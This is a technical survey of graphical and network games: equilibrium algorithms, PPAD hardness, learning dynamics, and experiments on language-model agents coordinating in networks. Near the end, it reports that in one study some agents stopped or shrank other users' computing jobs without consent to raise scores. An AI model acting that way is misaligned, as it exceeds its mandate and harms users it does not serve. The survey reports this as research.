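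TreeNash picks one player as the root, here Right, and starts at the other end. Left works out its best responses to each possible value of m. If m = 0, Middle is on B and Left should choose A, so l = 1. If m = 1, Left should choose B, so l = 0. If m = ½, both channels give Left the same payoff, so every l is a best response. Left passes Middle a table with a 1 for each pair of values (l, m) where l is a best response to m, and a 0 for every other pair.

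Middle then prepares a table for Right. A pair (r, m) gets a 1 if, for some value of l, Left's table has a 1 for l together with m, and m is a best response to l and r. Middle keeps a list of these values of l, which are called witnesses. Middle earns 3 − l − 2r from channel A and l + 2r from channel B, so it prefers A when l + 2r is below 3/2 and B when it is above. The table below shows the witness for each pair that gets a 1 and a dash for each pair that gets a 0.

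| | m = 0 | m = ½ | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **r = 0** | – | – | l = 0 |
| **r = ½** | l = 1 | l = ½ | l = 0 |
| **r = 1** | l = 1 | – | – |

The dash in the top left corner marks the case where Right and Middle are both on B. Left would respond with A, so Middle would earn 1 by staying on B and 2 by moving to A. Staying on B is not a best response for Middle, so no equilibrium can have both Right and Middle on B.

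Next, Right keeps only the three pairs in which r is a best response to m: r = 1 with m = 0, r = 0 with m = 1, and r = ½ with m = ½. Right picks one and tells Middle which m to use, and Middle looks up the witness and tells Left which l to use. The first pair gives the channels A, B, A; the second gives B, A, B; and in the third everyone tosses a coin. The operators earn 5 in total in either of the first two equilibria, but their total averages only 2.5 if they toss coins. Since the tables cover every equilibrium on the grid, the algorithm can also keep track of payoffs and pick the equilibrium with the highest total, or the one that is best for the worst-off player.

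The method works because Left's problem does not depend on Right's once m is fixed. Each player therefore needs to consider only its neighbours, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of players if each player's number of neighbours stays the same.

Players can use any probability, so a grid misses some equilibria. In the chain, m = ½ is consistent with every r between ¼ and ¾ as long as l = 3/2 − 2r, so there are infinitely many equilibria. The practical version of TreeNash uses a finer grid and accepts any response within ε of the best. Kearns shows that, regardless of the number of players, the grid's spacing can be proportional to ε/d, where d is the largest number of neighbours any player has. An exact version stores each table as a set of rectangles, but the number of rectangles can grow exponentially with the number of players.

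Finding exact equilibria quickly has proved difficult even on trees. Kearns recounts that he, Littman and Singh announced a fast exact algorithm in 2002, and that Edith Elkind, Leslie Ann Goldberg and Paul Goldberg later found an error in it and proved that no two-pass method can be both fast and exact. *Computing Good Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games* (Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg, 2007) showed that a good equilibrium can also be harder to write down than an arbitrary one. It gives an example of a three-player game on a chain, with whole-number payoffs, where the equilibrium with the highest total payoff requires one player to choose an action with probability √5 − 2, an irrational number, although the game has other equilibria in which every probability is rational.

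The approximate algorithm's weakness is instead that a player has to check every combination of its neighbours' strategies. If the largest neighbourhood has k players, the running time in the original analysis depends on (2ᵏ/ε)ᵏ, which is about 10⁴⁰ for k = 10 and ε = 0.1. Ortiz and Irfan (2016), in *FPTAS for Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Tree Graphical Games and Their Generalizations*, removed this exponential dependence for trees with a bounded number of actions. They round payoffs as well as probabilities, so the algorithm can add up the neighbours' contributions one at a time and store only a rounded running total. The improvement matters most for network games, whose descriptions stay small even when players have many neighbours.

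### NashProp on graphs with loops

A ring of players has no end to start from. *Nash Propagation for Loopy Graphical Games* (Ortiz and Kearns, 2003) handles this case with an algorithm called NashProp, in which every player prepares a table for every neighbour, as if that neighbour were the next step towards the root. All entries start at 1. In each round, a player changes an entry to 0 if it can no longer find a witness for it. Entries never change back, so on a finite grid the tables eventually stop changing. The process never removes an equilibrium, because an equilibrium's entries always have a witness.

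Other entries can survive too. In Hart and Mas-Colell's ring of three, each player wants to differ from the next, and in the only equilibrium everyone tosses a coin. The tables still keep the entry where player 1 chooses A and player 2 chooses B, because each player checks only its own neighbours. NashProp therefore needs another phase that searches for a consistent set of strategies. If the search assigns A to player 1, player 2 must choose B, and player 3 must also choose B to differ from player 1. Player 2 then matches player 3 and would rather switch, so the search has to go back and try other strategies.

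In the worst case, this backtracking takes impractically long. Ortiz and Kearns ran their program without backtracking 3,000 times, on rings, grids and similar graphs with 5 to 100 players, and it failed in only 3% of runs. But they drew the payoffs at random or gave players strong preferences, and neither method is designed to produce hard cases.

### Why sparse games can still be hard

Some graphical games are hard to solve, and a better algorithm is unlikely to change that, because finding a Nash equilibrium in a graphical game is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a mathematical argument guarantees that a solution exists but gives no quick way to find it. A typical example is a maze with exponentially many rooms, each with at most one way in and one way out. A trail that begins in a room with no way in must end somewhere, but following it to the end may take exponentially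 many steps. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a polynomial-time algorithm for one would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in PPAD. The number of steps such an algorithm takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found one for a PPAD-complete problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

Some games have no equilibrium unless players randomise. *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) recounts that deciding whether a graphical game has an equilibrium without randomising is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for this problem is also very unlikely to exist.

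Finding an equilibrium can be hard even when each player has few neighbours. Rubinstein (2014), in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium*, proved that for some small constant error, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete in network games with two actions and at most three neighbours per player. If players with two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1 all toss coins, each plays its best response at least half the time, so nobody can gain more than ½ by changing strategy. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022), in *Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games*, proved that finding strategies with any constant guarantee below ½ is PPAD-complete. Therefore, no fast algorithm can guarantee a smaller constant error than coin tossing in every such game, unless every problem in PPAD is easy.

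Their proof builds logic circuits out of players. A player who earns 1 for doing the opposite of its neighbour acts as a NOT gate, as Left does in the chain. A player with two neighbours acts as an AND gate if it earns 1 for choosing action 1 when both neighbours choose 1, and for choosing action 0 otherwise. Another component copies a signal to two outputs and forces at least one of them to be a definite 0 or 1. In a graph with loops, the circuit's output can feed back into its input, and finding an equilibrium then means finding values that are consistent around the loop.

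The problem may stay hard even if only most players must be close to equilibrium. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) starts from the conjecture that this relaxed problem still takes almost exponential time in network games where each player has two actions and at most three neighbours. The conjecture follows from two others. The first is that PPAD problems need roughly exponential time. The second, known as PCP for PPAD, is that a typical PPAD-complete problem stays hard when a small fraction of its conditions may fail. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) cites a manuscript, generated with an OpenAI model, that claims to prove one version of PCP for PPAD. It also shows that the fraction has to be small, since the circuit problem it studies becomes easy once more than a fifth of the conditions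 may fail.

These results limit what learning can achieve. If a learning rule that takes little compute to run always brought players close to a Nash equilibrium within a reasonable number of rounds, a computer could simulate it to solve a PPAD-complete problem quickly. So unless PPAD-complete problems can be solved quickly, every learning rule that takes little compute to run will, in some sparse games, take impractically long to get close to an equilibrium or never do so. This argument also covers rules that use the other players' payoffs, which Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem does not.

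Equilibria remain easy to compute in some games whose graphs have many loops. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a result by Yang Cai and Constantinos Daskalakis on network games in which the players' payoffs always sum to zero. These games keep the main advantages of two-player zero-sum games, including a fast way to compute an equilibrium.

### Finding a correlated equilibrium

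A correlated equilibrium is easier to find than a Nash equilibrium because its conditions are linear. The unknowns are the probabilities of each combination of actions, and each condition limits a weighted sum of them. A Nash equilibrium also requires each of these probabilities to be the product of the players' separate probabilities, which makes the problem nonlinear. Standard methods can solve the linear system, but with 20 players and two actions each, it has more than a million unknowns.

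However, it has only 40 obedience conditions, two for each player. A player told to choose A must not gain by choosing B, and a player told to choose B must not gain by choosing A. Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden exploited this imbalance in a method called "ellipsoid against hope". It searches for weights on the 40 conditions such that the weighted total gain from disobeying would be positive in every combination of actions. No such weights exist, because every game has a correlated equilibrium. For each set of weights it tries, the method finds independent strategies for the players that rule those weights out. After a polynomial number of attempts, a suitable mixture of these strategies is a correlated equilibrium. Each attempt requires only the players' expected payoffs, which are easy to compute from the small tables of a graphical game.

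*Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm* (2010) showed that the original method guaranteed only an approximate equilibrium. *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2010) gave a version that finds an exact one.

Finding the best correlated equilibrium, such as the one with the highest total payoff, is NP-hard in general graphical games. Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2011), in *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games*, call this unsurprising because even finding the combination of actions with the highest total payoff is NP-hard in these games, without requiring that players be willing to follow it. The problem becomes tractable when the graph has bounded treewidth, a measure of how far it is from being a tree. Trees have treewidth 1, while a square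 grid with n players on each side has treewidth n. Jiang and Leyton-Brown show that the problem is also tractable for network games on trees, even when a player has so many neighbours that a full payoff table would be too large.

The best and worst correlated equilibria bound the long-run average payoffs of any players whose swap regret vanishes. In the chain of operators, the total payoff is 2 when Left and Middle differ, plus 3 when Middle and Right differ. Left and Right follow their recommendations only if each differs from Middle at least half the time. The total payoff in any correlated equilibrium is therefore between 2.5 and 5. If the three operators' swap regret vanishes, their long-run average total is in the same range, whatever learning rules they use.

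### Local signals are enough

*Correlated Equilibria in Graphical Games* (Kakade, Kearns and colleagues, 2003) showed that most of the detail in a correlated equilibrium has no effect on payoffs. A player's payoff and obedience conditions depend only on the actions in its neighbourhood, which consists of the player and its neighbours. If two distributions give the same probability to each combination of actions within every neighbourhood, then every player has the same expected payoff under both, and either both are correlated equilibria or neither is.

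From all the distributions that agree in this way, Kakade and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy. They prove that it has the form

P(a) = (1/Z) × ψ₁(a¹) × ψ₂(a²) × … × ψₙ(aⁿ),

where aⁱ is the combination of actions in player i's neighbourhood, ψᵢ is a function that gives each such combination a weight of zero or more, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a Markov network, a standard way to describe many random variables when each depends directly on only a few others. With 20 agents and three neighbours each, it takes 320 numbers, the same as the game.

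Every correlated equilibrium therefore has a counterpart that gives each player the same expected payoff and can be represented by a Markov network on almost the same graph. The network may need extra edges because players who share a neighbour can also depend on each other directly. In a chain, for example, we must know the actions of two adjacent players, not just one, before the players on either side of them become independent. For trees, Kakade and colleagues find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff in polynomial time by solving a small linear program whose unknowns are the neighbourhood probabilities.

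Coordinating agents therefore don't need a system-wide signal to get the same payoffs. Suppose two operators are in one city and two are in another, and a national broadcast tells both pairs to use either A and B or B and A. The operators in each pair avoid each other, and the two cities also make matching choices. But the match between cities doesn't affect anyone's payoff, so a separate coin toss in each city would produce the same payoffs.

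In a connected graph, the choices of distant operators can still depend on each other. Suppose a long chain of operators follows either the pattern A, B, A, B, … or its reverse, with equal probability. The first operator's channel then determines the last one's. This is still a Markov network on the chain, because the whole pattern follows from each operator differing from the next. Kearns interprets the theorem as showing that only local sources of random bits are required. That needs a qualification here, because independent coin tosses at different points of the chain could not produce the alternating pattern. Local devices would have to relay a signal from neighbour to neighbour, though they would not need a central broadcaster.

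The theorem preserves the players' payoffs but not necessarily long-range correlations, which can matter to outsiders even when they don't affect any agent's payoff. For instance, a regulator may worry that all the agents could fail on the same day.

### Coordination graphs in reinforcement learning

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning call the same structure a coordination graph, in which the value of a joint action is a sum of terms that each depend on only a few agents. A factored Markov decision process extends this to a changing environment by splitting its state into variables that each depend on only a few others. Garrido-Merchán matches both to graphical games, and network games correspond to the case where every term involves two agents.

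The graph greatly reduces the computation needed to find the best joint action. Garrido-Merchán considers a chain of 20 agents with five actions each, giving about 95 trillion joint actions. Variable elimination starts with the agent at one end, which reports the highest value it could add for each of its neighbour's five actions. The neighbour adds these numbers to its own terms and reports to the next agent in the same way. The agent at the other end picks its best action, and the other agents then choose in turn back along the chain. This takes 19 × 25 = 475 operations. The procedure has the same two passes as TreeNash, but its messages contain best values rather than lists of consistent strategies. On graphs with loops, the max-plus algorithm sends similar messages and returns an approximate answer.

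The computation is easier only if the value is actually a sum of local terms. A neural network trained on the whole system will not generally learn such a sum unless its architecture forces it to, and a network with that architecture cannot represent values that are not sums of local terms.

Coordination graphs also assume that the agents share one objective. In the pricing table, a program that maximised the two sellers' joint profit would choose two high prices for a total profit of 20, although each seller would gain by undercutting the other. This is the right calculation if one company owns both shops, but if a software vendor ran the same program for two competitors, it would compute the prices a cartel would set.

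### Computing an equilibrium is not learning one

Kearns and colleagues restrict their definition to one-stage games, and much of the saving disappears when players can react to the past. Consider 20 agents with two actions, three neighbours and one round of recall. If each agent sees only its own neighbourhood, there are 16 possible histories and 65,536 strategies per agent. If each agent sees what everyone did, there are 2²⁰ histories, and the number of strategies per agent has more than 315,000 digits. The ellipsoid against hope algorithm doesn't work here, because it requires the number of strategies to stay polynomial in the size of the game's description. *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (2025) notes that games with several stages generally break this requirement. A seller that reacts to prices outside its neighbourhood also creates a link that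 is missing from the stage game's graph.

Even within a single round, these algorithms rely on cooperation that learners may not provide. In TreeNash and NashProp, players must report their tables honestly, and Kearns points out that players could have an incentive to depart from NashProp if they ran it themselves. For example, a player that prefers one equilibrium could leave the others out of its table.

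The algorithms also select among equilibria by design, whereas the outcome of learning depends on the players' starting beliefs and learning rules. If Left, Middle and Right used fictitious play and started with the same beliefs as the two operators who kept jamming each other, they too would switch channels together for ever and earn nothing. TreeNash would need two passes to find them an equilibrium worth 5 a round.

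## Do agents on a network learn to coordinate?

An agent using fictitious play on a network needs no messages from the others and only has to watch its neighbours. Ewerhart and Valkanova (2020), in *Fictitious play in networks*, found that when every player follows this rule, whether play reaches an equilibrium depends on the games neighbours play with each other and, for some kinds of game, on whether the graph has a cycle.

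### Zero-sum networks

A zero-sum network is a network game in which the players' payoffs add up to zero, whatever actions they choose. The game along a single edge doesn't have to be zero-sum. Some models in which attackers and defenders spread limited resources over several targets are zero-sum networks.

Ewerhart and Valkanova prove that continuous-time fictitious play reaches the set of Nash equilibria in every zero-sum network. Their proof extends the duality gap from two players to many. Let x be the list of all players' frequencies so far, and let

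L = Σᵢ [ maxₐ uᵢ(a, x) − uᵢ(x) ].

The bracket is the most player i could gain by switching to a best response, so L, like the duality gap, is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum network the terms uᵢ(x) add up to zero, so only the best-response payoffs remain in L.

Multiplying L by the elapsed time t gives the total that the players' current best responses would have earned if they had used them from the start. As play continues, each best response adds what it earns against the neighbours' current actions. Since everyone is playing a best response, these additions are the players' current payoffs, which sum to zero. When a player switches actions, the old and new actions have equal totals at that moment, so the switch doesn't make tL jump. The product tL therefore stays constant, and L shrinks in proportion to 1/t. L is a Lyapunov function, meaning that it keeps falling until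 the system reaches equilibrium.

The argument requires each player's payoff to be a sum of payoffs from two-player games with its neighbours. A player can then use each neighbour's action frequencies separately to work out what an action would have earned. If a payoff depends on what two others do in the same round, the separate frequencies aren't enough. Ewerhart and Valkanova show this by adding a third player to Shapley's cycling game. The third player has only one action and pays whatever the other two win, so the game is zero-sum, but the first two still cycle as before. The third player's payoff can't be written as a sum of payoffs from two-player games, because it depends on whether the other two play a winning combination.

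The 1/t rate is the same for networks of any size, but L is the sum of what all the players could gain by switching to a best response. If L equals 1 in a network of 100 players, each player might be able to gain 0.01, or one player might be able to gain 1. Ewerhart and Valkanova therefore note that a larger network may take longer to bring every player close to a best response. When play happens in separate rounds instead of continuous time, it still reaches the equilibria, but they give no upper bound on how long this takes. It can be slow, since the slow two-player examples are also zero-sum networks. They also show that fictitious play leaves no external regret in the long run in these networks, unlike in the game of the two radio operators who kept jamming each other.

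The convergence result also covers some networks that are not zero-sum. Suppose each pair of neighbours competes for a prize through costly effort. If both value the prize equally, giving each player a subsidy equal to its rival's cost of effort would make the total payoff constant. Because the subsidy depends only on the rival's effort, it wouldn't change the player's best response. Fictitious play therefore converges in the original network too. If rivals value the prize differently, fictitious play can fail to converge. In one example with three rivals in a triangle, the only equilibrium is for all of them to hold back, but they can take turns escalating for ever, with each turn lasting as long as all the play before it.

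### When every pair would settle on its own

Fictitious play also converges if the game along every edge is an exact potential game, the kind discussed so far. The sum of the edges' potentials is then a potential for the whole network. When a player changes its action, its gain along each edge equals the change in that edge's potential, so its total gain equals the change in the sum.

In a weighted potential game, a player's gain from changing its action is the change in the potential multiplied by a positive weight, which can differ between the two players. Two players still converge in such a game, but Ewerhart and Valkanova found a triangular network of three players, each choosing between high and low, that does not. The following payoffs produce the cycle they report.

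| Player | Earns 5 for | Earns 1 for |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | differing from player 3 | matching player 2 |
| **2** | matching player 1 | matching player 3 |
| **3** | matching player 2 | differing from player 1 |

The two players on each edge want the same outcome. Players 1 and 2 want to match, as do 2 and 3, while 1 and 3 want to differ. Each pair would settle if the third player were absent. But each player cares five times as much about one neighbour as about the other, so 2 follows 1, 3 follows 2, and 1 moves away from 3. If player 1 chooses high, the others eventually follow, and player 1 then switches to low. The record of past play doubles in length between one switch and the next, and each player's share of high choices keeps swinging between 1/9 and 8/9, although in the only equilibrium each player chooses high or low with equal probability.

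Fictitious play converges if we remove the edge between players 1 and 3. Dividing all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change its choices, so we can divide player 2's by 5 and player 3's by 25. The edge between 1 and 2 is then worth 1 to both players, and the edge between 2 and 3 is worth 1/5 to both. Each edge now has an exact potential, which is why play converges. If we put the third edge back, it is worth 1/25 to player 3 and 5 to player 1, and no other choice of divisors makes all three edges match. On a tree, we can rescale the players one at a time along the edges without having to adjust any of them twice, so fictitious play converges in every network of weighted potential games without cycles. The line of three radio operators, Left, Middle and Right, is one such network.

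Therefore, even if an engineer tests agents two at a time and every pair converges, the full network may never converge. Ewerhart and Valkanova also cite examples by Aner Sela in which a network converges although none of its two-player games would converge alone.

### Changing states and anonymous groups

The games so far stay the same from round to round. In a Markov game, the players' actions also affect a state that determines later payoffs. For instance, a target's protection may improve each time somebody attacks it. Players then care about the current payoff plus the value of the next state, and a network structure is useful only if this total is still a sum over pairs of players.

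Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023), in *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*, show that this condition is very restrictive. With more than two players, only a player with an edge to everyone else can influence how the state changes, so if there is no such player, nobody can. Park and colleagues prove that a version of fictitious play converges to a stationary equilibrium when the network is a star, with one central player connected to all the others and no other edges. In a stationary equilibrium, each player's choice probabilities depend only on the current state. Without the restriction to stars, even approximating a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, although finding a coarse correlated equilibrium is easy in one-stage network games.

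In a large group, a learner that doesn't know its payoffs has to try a huge number of combinations of actions. Kara and Başar (2025), in *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)*, reduce this number for games in which a player's payoff depends only on how many others choose each action. Each player records those counts instead of who chose what. With five players and three actions each, a player then has 45 payoffs to learn instead of 243.

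Tracking how many neighbours use each channel produces different beliefs from tracking each neighbour separately. Suppose two neighbours swap channels every round, so that exactly one of them is always on A. A player that tracks them separately believes that each uses A half the time, and expects to find both there in a quarter of rounds. A player that tracks counts knows that this never happens. If each neighbour on A lowers the player's payoff by 1, both beliefs imply an expected loss of 1. In anonymous network games the two methods therefore lead to the same choices, and Kara and Başar prove that one converges exactly when the other does. If interference occurred only when both neighbours were on A, the choices could differ.

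Kara and Başar tested the method in a simulation in which four players each played rock-paper-scissors against the other three and learned their payoffs from noisy results. The players got close to equilibrium faster when they tracked how many others chose each action than when they tracked each player separately or used Q-learning that ignored the others' actions. But the method requires every player to be affected by all the others in the same way, so it doesn't apply to a sparse graph in which each player is affected only by its neighbours.

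### Which convention spreads

A coordination game usually has several equilibria, and a proof that play converges doesn't establish which one the players will reach. Suppose agents on a long line each choose between an old and a new protocol. An agent using the old protocol earns 2 from each neighbour, whatever the neighbour uses. An agent using the new one earns 3 from each neighbour that also uses it and 0 from each that doesn't. An agent with two neighbours therefore earns 6 if everyone uses the new protocol and 4 if everyone uses the old one.

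Suppose all agents start with the new protocol (N) except two adjacent agents, who start with the old one (O). In each round, every agent best responds to its neighbours' latest choices.

| Round | Part of the line |
|---|---|
| 0 | N N N O O N N N |
| 1 | N N O O O O N N |
| 2 | N O O O O O O N |
| 3 | O O O O O O O O |

An agent with one neighbour on each protocol earns 4 from the old one and 3 from the new one, so the old protocol spreads by one agent on each side per round. If two agents instead adopt the new protocol in a population that uses the old one, both switch back in the next round. The old protocol takes over because it is safer, even though everyone earns less when all use it. Game theorists call such an action risk dominant, meaning that it is the best choice for a player who thinks a neighbour is equally likely to choose either action.

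Imitation gives a different result. Suppose each agent copies whoever earned most among itself and its two neighbours. A new-protocol agent at the border earns only 3, but its neighbour further inside earns 6, so it keeps the new protocol. The old-protocol agent across the border earns 4 and its new-protocol neighbour earns only 3, so it doesn't switch. The border stays where it is and both conventions survive.

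Stephen Morris analysed contagion under best responses in 2000. An agent adopts the old protocol if at least a third of its neighbours use it, and the new protocol if at least two thirds do. Morris defined a network's contagion threshold as the largest fraction of neighbours that an action can require and still spread from a finite group to everyone. The threshold is 1/2 on a line but only 1/4 on a square grid, where each agent has four neighbours. The old protocol therefore cannot take over a grid from a finite group. If we draw a rectangle around any such group, each agent outside has at most one of its four neighbours inside, which is less than a third, so the protocol cannot spread beyond the rectangle. Morris proved that no network has a threshold above 1/2, so only a risk-dominant action can spread in this way.

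Lawrence Blume and Glenn Ellison, in separate papers from 1993, studied local interaction among players who sometimes make mistakes. Suppose agents revise their choices one at a time, applying the logit formula from smooth fictitious play to their neighbours' current actions. The long-run probability of each pattern of choices is then proportional to exp(potential/τ). In the protocol game, each edge adds 2 to the potential if both agents use the old protocol, 1 if both use the new one, and 0 if they differ. On a ring of 20 agents, the potential is 40 if all use the old protocol and 20 if all use the new one. With τ = 1, agents are therefore e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as likely to all be using the old protocol as to all be using the new one.

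Ellison showed that local interaction also makes such a change much faster. Suppose 100 agents use the new protocol and each switches by mistake with probability 1% in each round. On a ring, two adjacent mistakes are enough to start a takeover, which has about a 1% chance of happening each round. If every agent interacts with all the others, about a third of them must switch by mistake in the same round, which has a probability below 10⁻⁴¹.

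### Tasks with a common goal

In experiments with people, network structure affected how easily they coordinated. In 2006, Michael Kearns, Siddharth Suri and Nick Montfort asked groups to colour a network in which each person controlled one node and tried to pick a different colour from their neighbours. People found networks based on a ring easier than networks with a few highly connected hubs, and rings with shortcuts easier than rings without them. Showing people more of the network helped in some structures and hurt in others.

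Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AgentsNet*, set language-model agents similar tasks. Each agent was a copy of the same model and knew only its own name, the number of agents and its neighbours' names. The agents exchanged messages with their neighbours for a fixed number of rounds, and then each gave one final answer. There were five tasks:

- Consensus required everyone to choose the same value, 0 or 1.
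- Leader election required exactly one agent to call itself the leader.
- Matching required agents to form pairs until no two unpaired agents were neighbours.
- Colouring required each agent to join a different group from all its neighbours.
- Vertex cover required the agents to appoint coordinators so that every edge had a coordinator at one end or both, with no coordinator superfluous.

All the agents had the same goal, and a run counted as solved only if the whole network was correct. The table gives the percentage of runs that four of the models solved on 27 networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents.

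| Model | Consensus | Leader election | Matching | Colouring | Vertex cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 99 | 89 | 75 | 62 | 73 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 100 | 96 | 55 | 58 | 40 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 85 | 69 | 36 | 32 | 16 |
| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 99 | 86 | 12 | 5 | 22 |

Agents could soon solve this colouring problem by moving one at a time, because there was one more group than the largest number of neighbours any agent had. An agent that clashed with a neighbour could always switch to a group none of its neighbours was in, and each such move would reduce the number of clashes. The problem was difficult because the agents acted at the same time without an agreed procedure. When Grötschla and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that some agents agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, and others assumed a strategy without telling their neighbours.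 Agents also tended to accept what neighbours told them, including mistakes.

Success fell as networks grew. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only model that Grötschla and colleagues tested on larger networks, solved almost nothing with 100 agents. Part of this decline comes from the scoring, which counts a run as a success only if every agent is correct. If each agent independently did its part correctly 98% of the time, a network of 16 would succeed in 72% of runs and a network of 100 in only 13%. The models date from the first half of 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

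Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, tried to supply the missing procedure by giving agents in 16-agent networks different amounts of a standard algorithm, from short descriptions of its subroutines to the full pseudocode. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, pseudocode for the subroutines cut the typical number of clashing edges in the colouring task from two or three to fewer than one. But in the matching task, the full pseudocode raised the typical number of errors from between one and two to between three and four. Guidance also helped Llama 3.1 8B but made little difference to Qwen 2.5 7B. An ordinary program running the same algorithm solved every instance of these tasks, so a designer who knows the right algorithm may not need a language model to execute it.

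How agents are connected can greatly affect their coordination, even when the model stays the same. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) reports that success at coordinating large groups fell from above 90% to below 30% when the communication structure was a poor fit.

Identical agents have particular difficulty when they need to make different choices, as the two radio operators did. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested a simple remedy in groups of nine agents that shared a resource and could together complete up to eight jobs. Some groups got no extra information, some got one random-looking number that all nine agents saw, and in others each agent got a different number. Groups using a model labelled Sol completed an average of 6.00 jobs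 without a number, 5.12 with a common number and 7.25 with different numbers. Gemini groups also averaged 7.25 with different numbers, up from 5.04 without any. A third model, Haiku, made the same choice in every condition.

Giving agents different numbers barely changed how often they chose the main option, but it changed how those choices were distributed within each group. Sol agents chose it 160 times out of 216 with common numbers and 158 times with different ones. A mediator in a correlated equilibrium also gives each player private advice, but nobody told these agents what their numbers meant. Many groups still used them to divide up the work.

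### Games with separate payoffs

In the AgentsNet tasks, no agent could gain by spoiling the solution. Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, instead had 50 agents play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with their neighbours. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 3 points and mutual defection gave each 1, while an agent that defected against a cooperator got 5 and the cooperator got 0. The agents ran on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, and their prompts gave them one of 16 personality types. They chose an action for each neighbour separately, unlike players in a network game, who choose one action for all their neighbours.

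Over 20 rounds, both agents cooperated along 48% of edges in a regular network, where each agent had four neighbours. The figure was 46% when random shortcuts replaced a tenth of the edges of a ring-like network, 37% when they replaced half, and 42% in a network with hubs. Qiu found that the regular and shortcut networks ranked in the same order with other models and with up to 300 agents.

Qiu's explanation is that tightly clustered neighbourhoods protect cooperators in the regular network, while shortcuts let defectors reach them. The measured clustering doesn't fit this. Clustering, the tendency of an agent's neighbours to be neighbours of each other, was 0.09 in the regular network, the lowest of the four networks. It was 0.34 in the network with a few shortcuts, which had less cooperation. Something about the networks evidently affects these agents, but clustering cannot be the whole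 reason.

The hubs' personalities had a larger effect. When Qiu gave the five best-connected agents a sociable, considerate personality, mutual cooperation rose from 44% to 68%. With a commanding, goal-driven one, it fell to 28%. Part of this effect is direct, because the personality prompt changes how the hubs play and they take part in many of the games.

Agents seem to have cooperated mainly because of their prompts and what they saw their neighbours do. Removing the record of a pair's earlier moves barely changed the results, but removing information about neighbours' past behaviour cut cooperation from about 45% to 25%. An agent that ignores its history with a partner cannot punish that partner for defecting, so this cooperation differs from the kind that the folk theorem describes.

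### A separate agent for each user

Most deployed agents fall between these two cases. Their users want different things but would all benefit from a sensible compromise. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this situation in 77 scenarios with five recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. It compared a single agent that served every user, called a coordinator, with teams in which each user had a separate agent.

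The scenarios had four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget too small for all their jobs, programmers who needed to merge their code before a deadline, patients who needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups placing a joint order or booking. The table compares coordinators with teams whose agents could message each other. The first two rows give the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible, and the third gives the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing out.

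| | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| **Merging code** | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| **Clinic** | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and coordinators honoured it about twice as often as teams did. Without messages, teams sharing the computing budget achieved only 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. But at the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, teams without messages did at least as well as teams with them for four of the five models.

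Larger teams sharing the computing budget did worse, partly because many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5. A shared budget links every agent to every other, so an agent can't consider only a few neighbours as it could on a sparse graph.

The teams seem to have done badly more because the agents lacked a common plan than because each pursued its own user's interests. Several remedies worked without changing what any user wanted. In the code-merging setting, Opus 5 teams achieved about 97% of the best possible value when the agents knew the release manager's order of priority, which was better than the coordinator did. At the clinic, stricter instructions about booking and following up raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%. In a true Prisoner's Dilemma,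 by contrast, agents that knew the best joint plan would still have an incentive to depart from it. Agents that pushed harder for their users might also have ignored the release manager's priorities.

Timing caused much of the trouble with joint orders. In 94 to 99% of team runs that ended in an order, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in view only 47 to 67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages. With the check, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when rerun without it.

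A team's score also may not reflect how its agents treat each other. With the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

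## Which learning rules cannot sustain high prices?

Coordination was the aim in most of those tasks, but when competing sellers coordinate on a high price, they harm buyers. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, identify a large class of learning rules that prevent this. They require only that a learner eventually give up any action that has almost always done worse than some other action. If two similar sellers follow such rules in a standard model of price competition, their prices end up close to the Nash equilibrium of the stage game, also called the competitive price.

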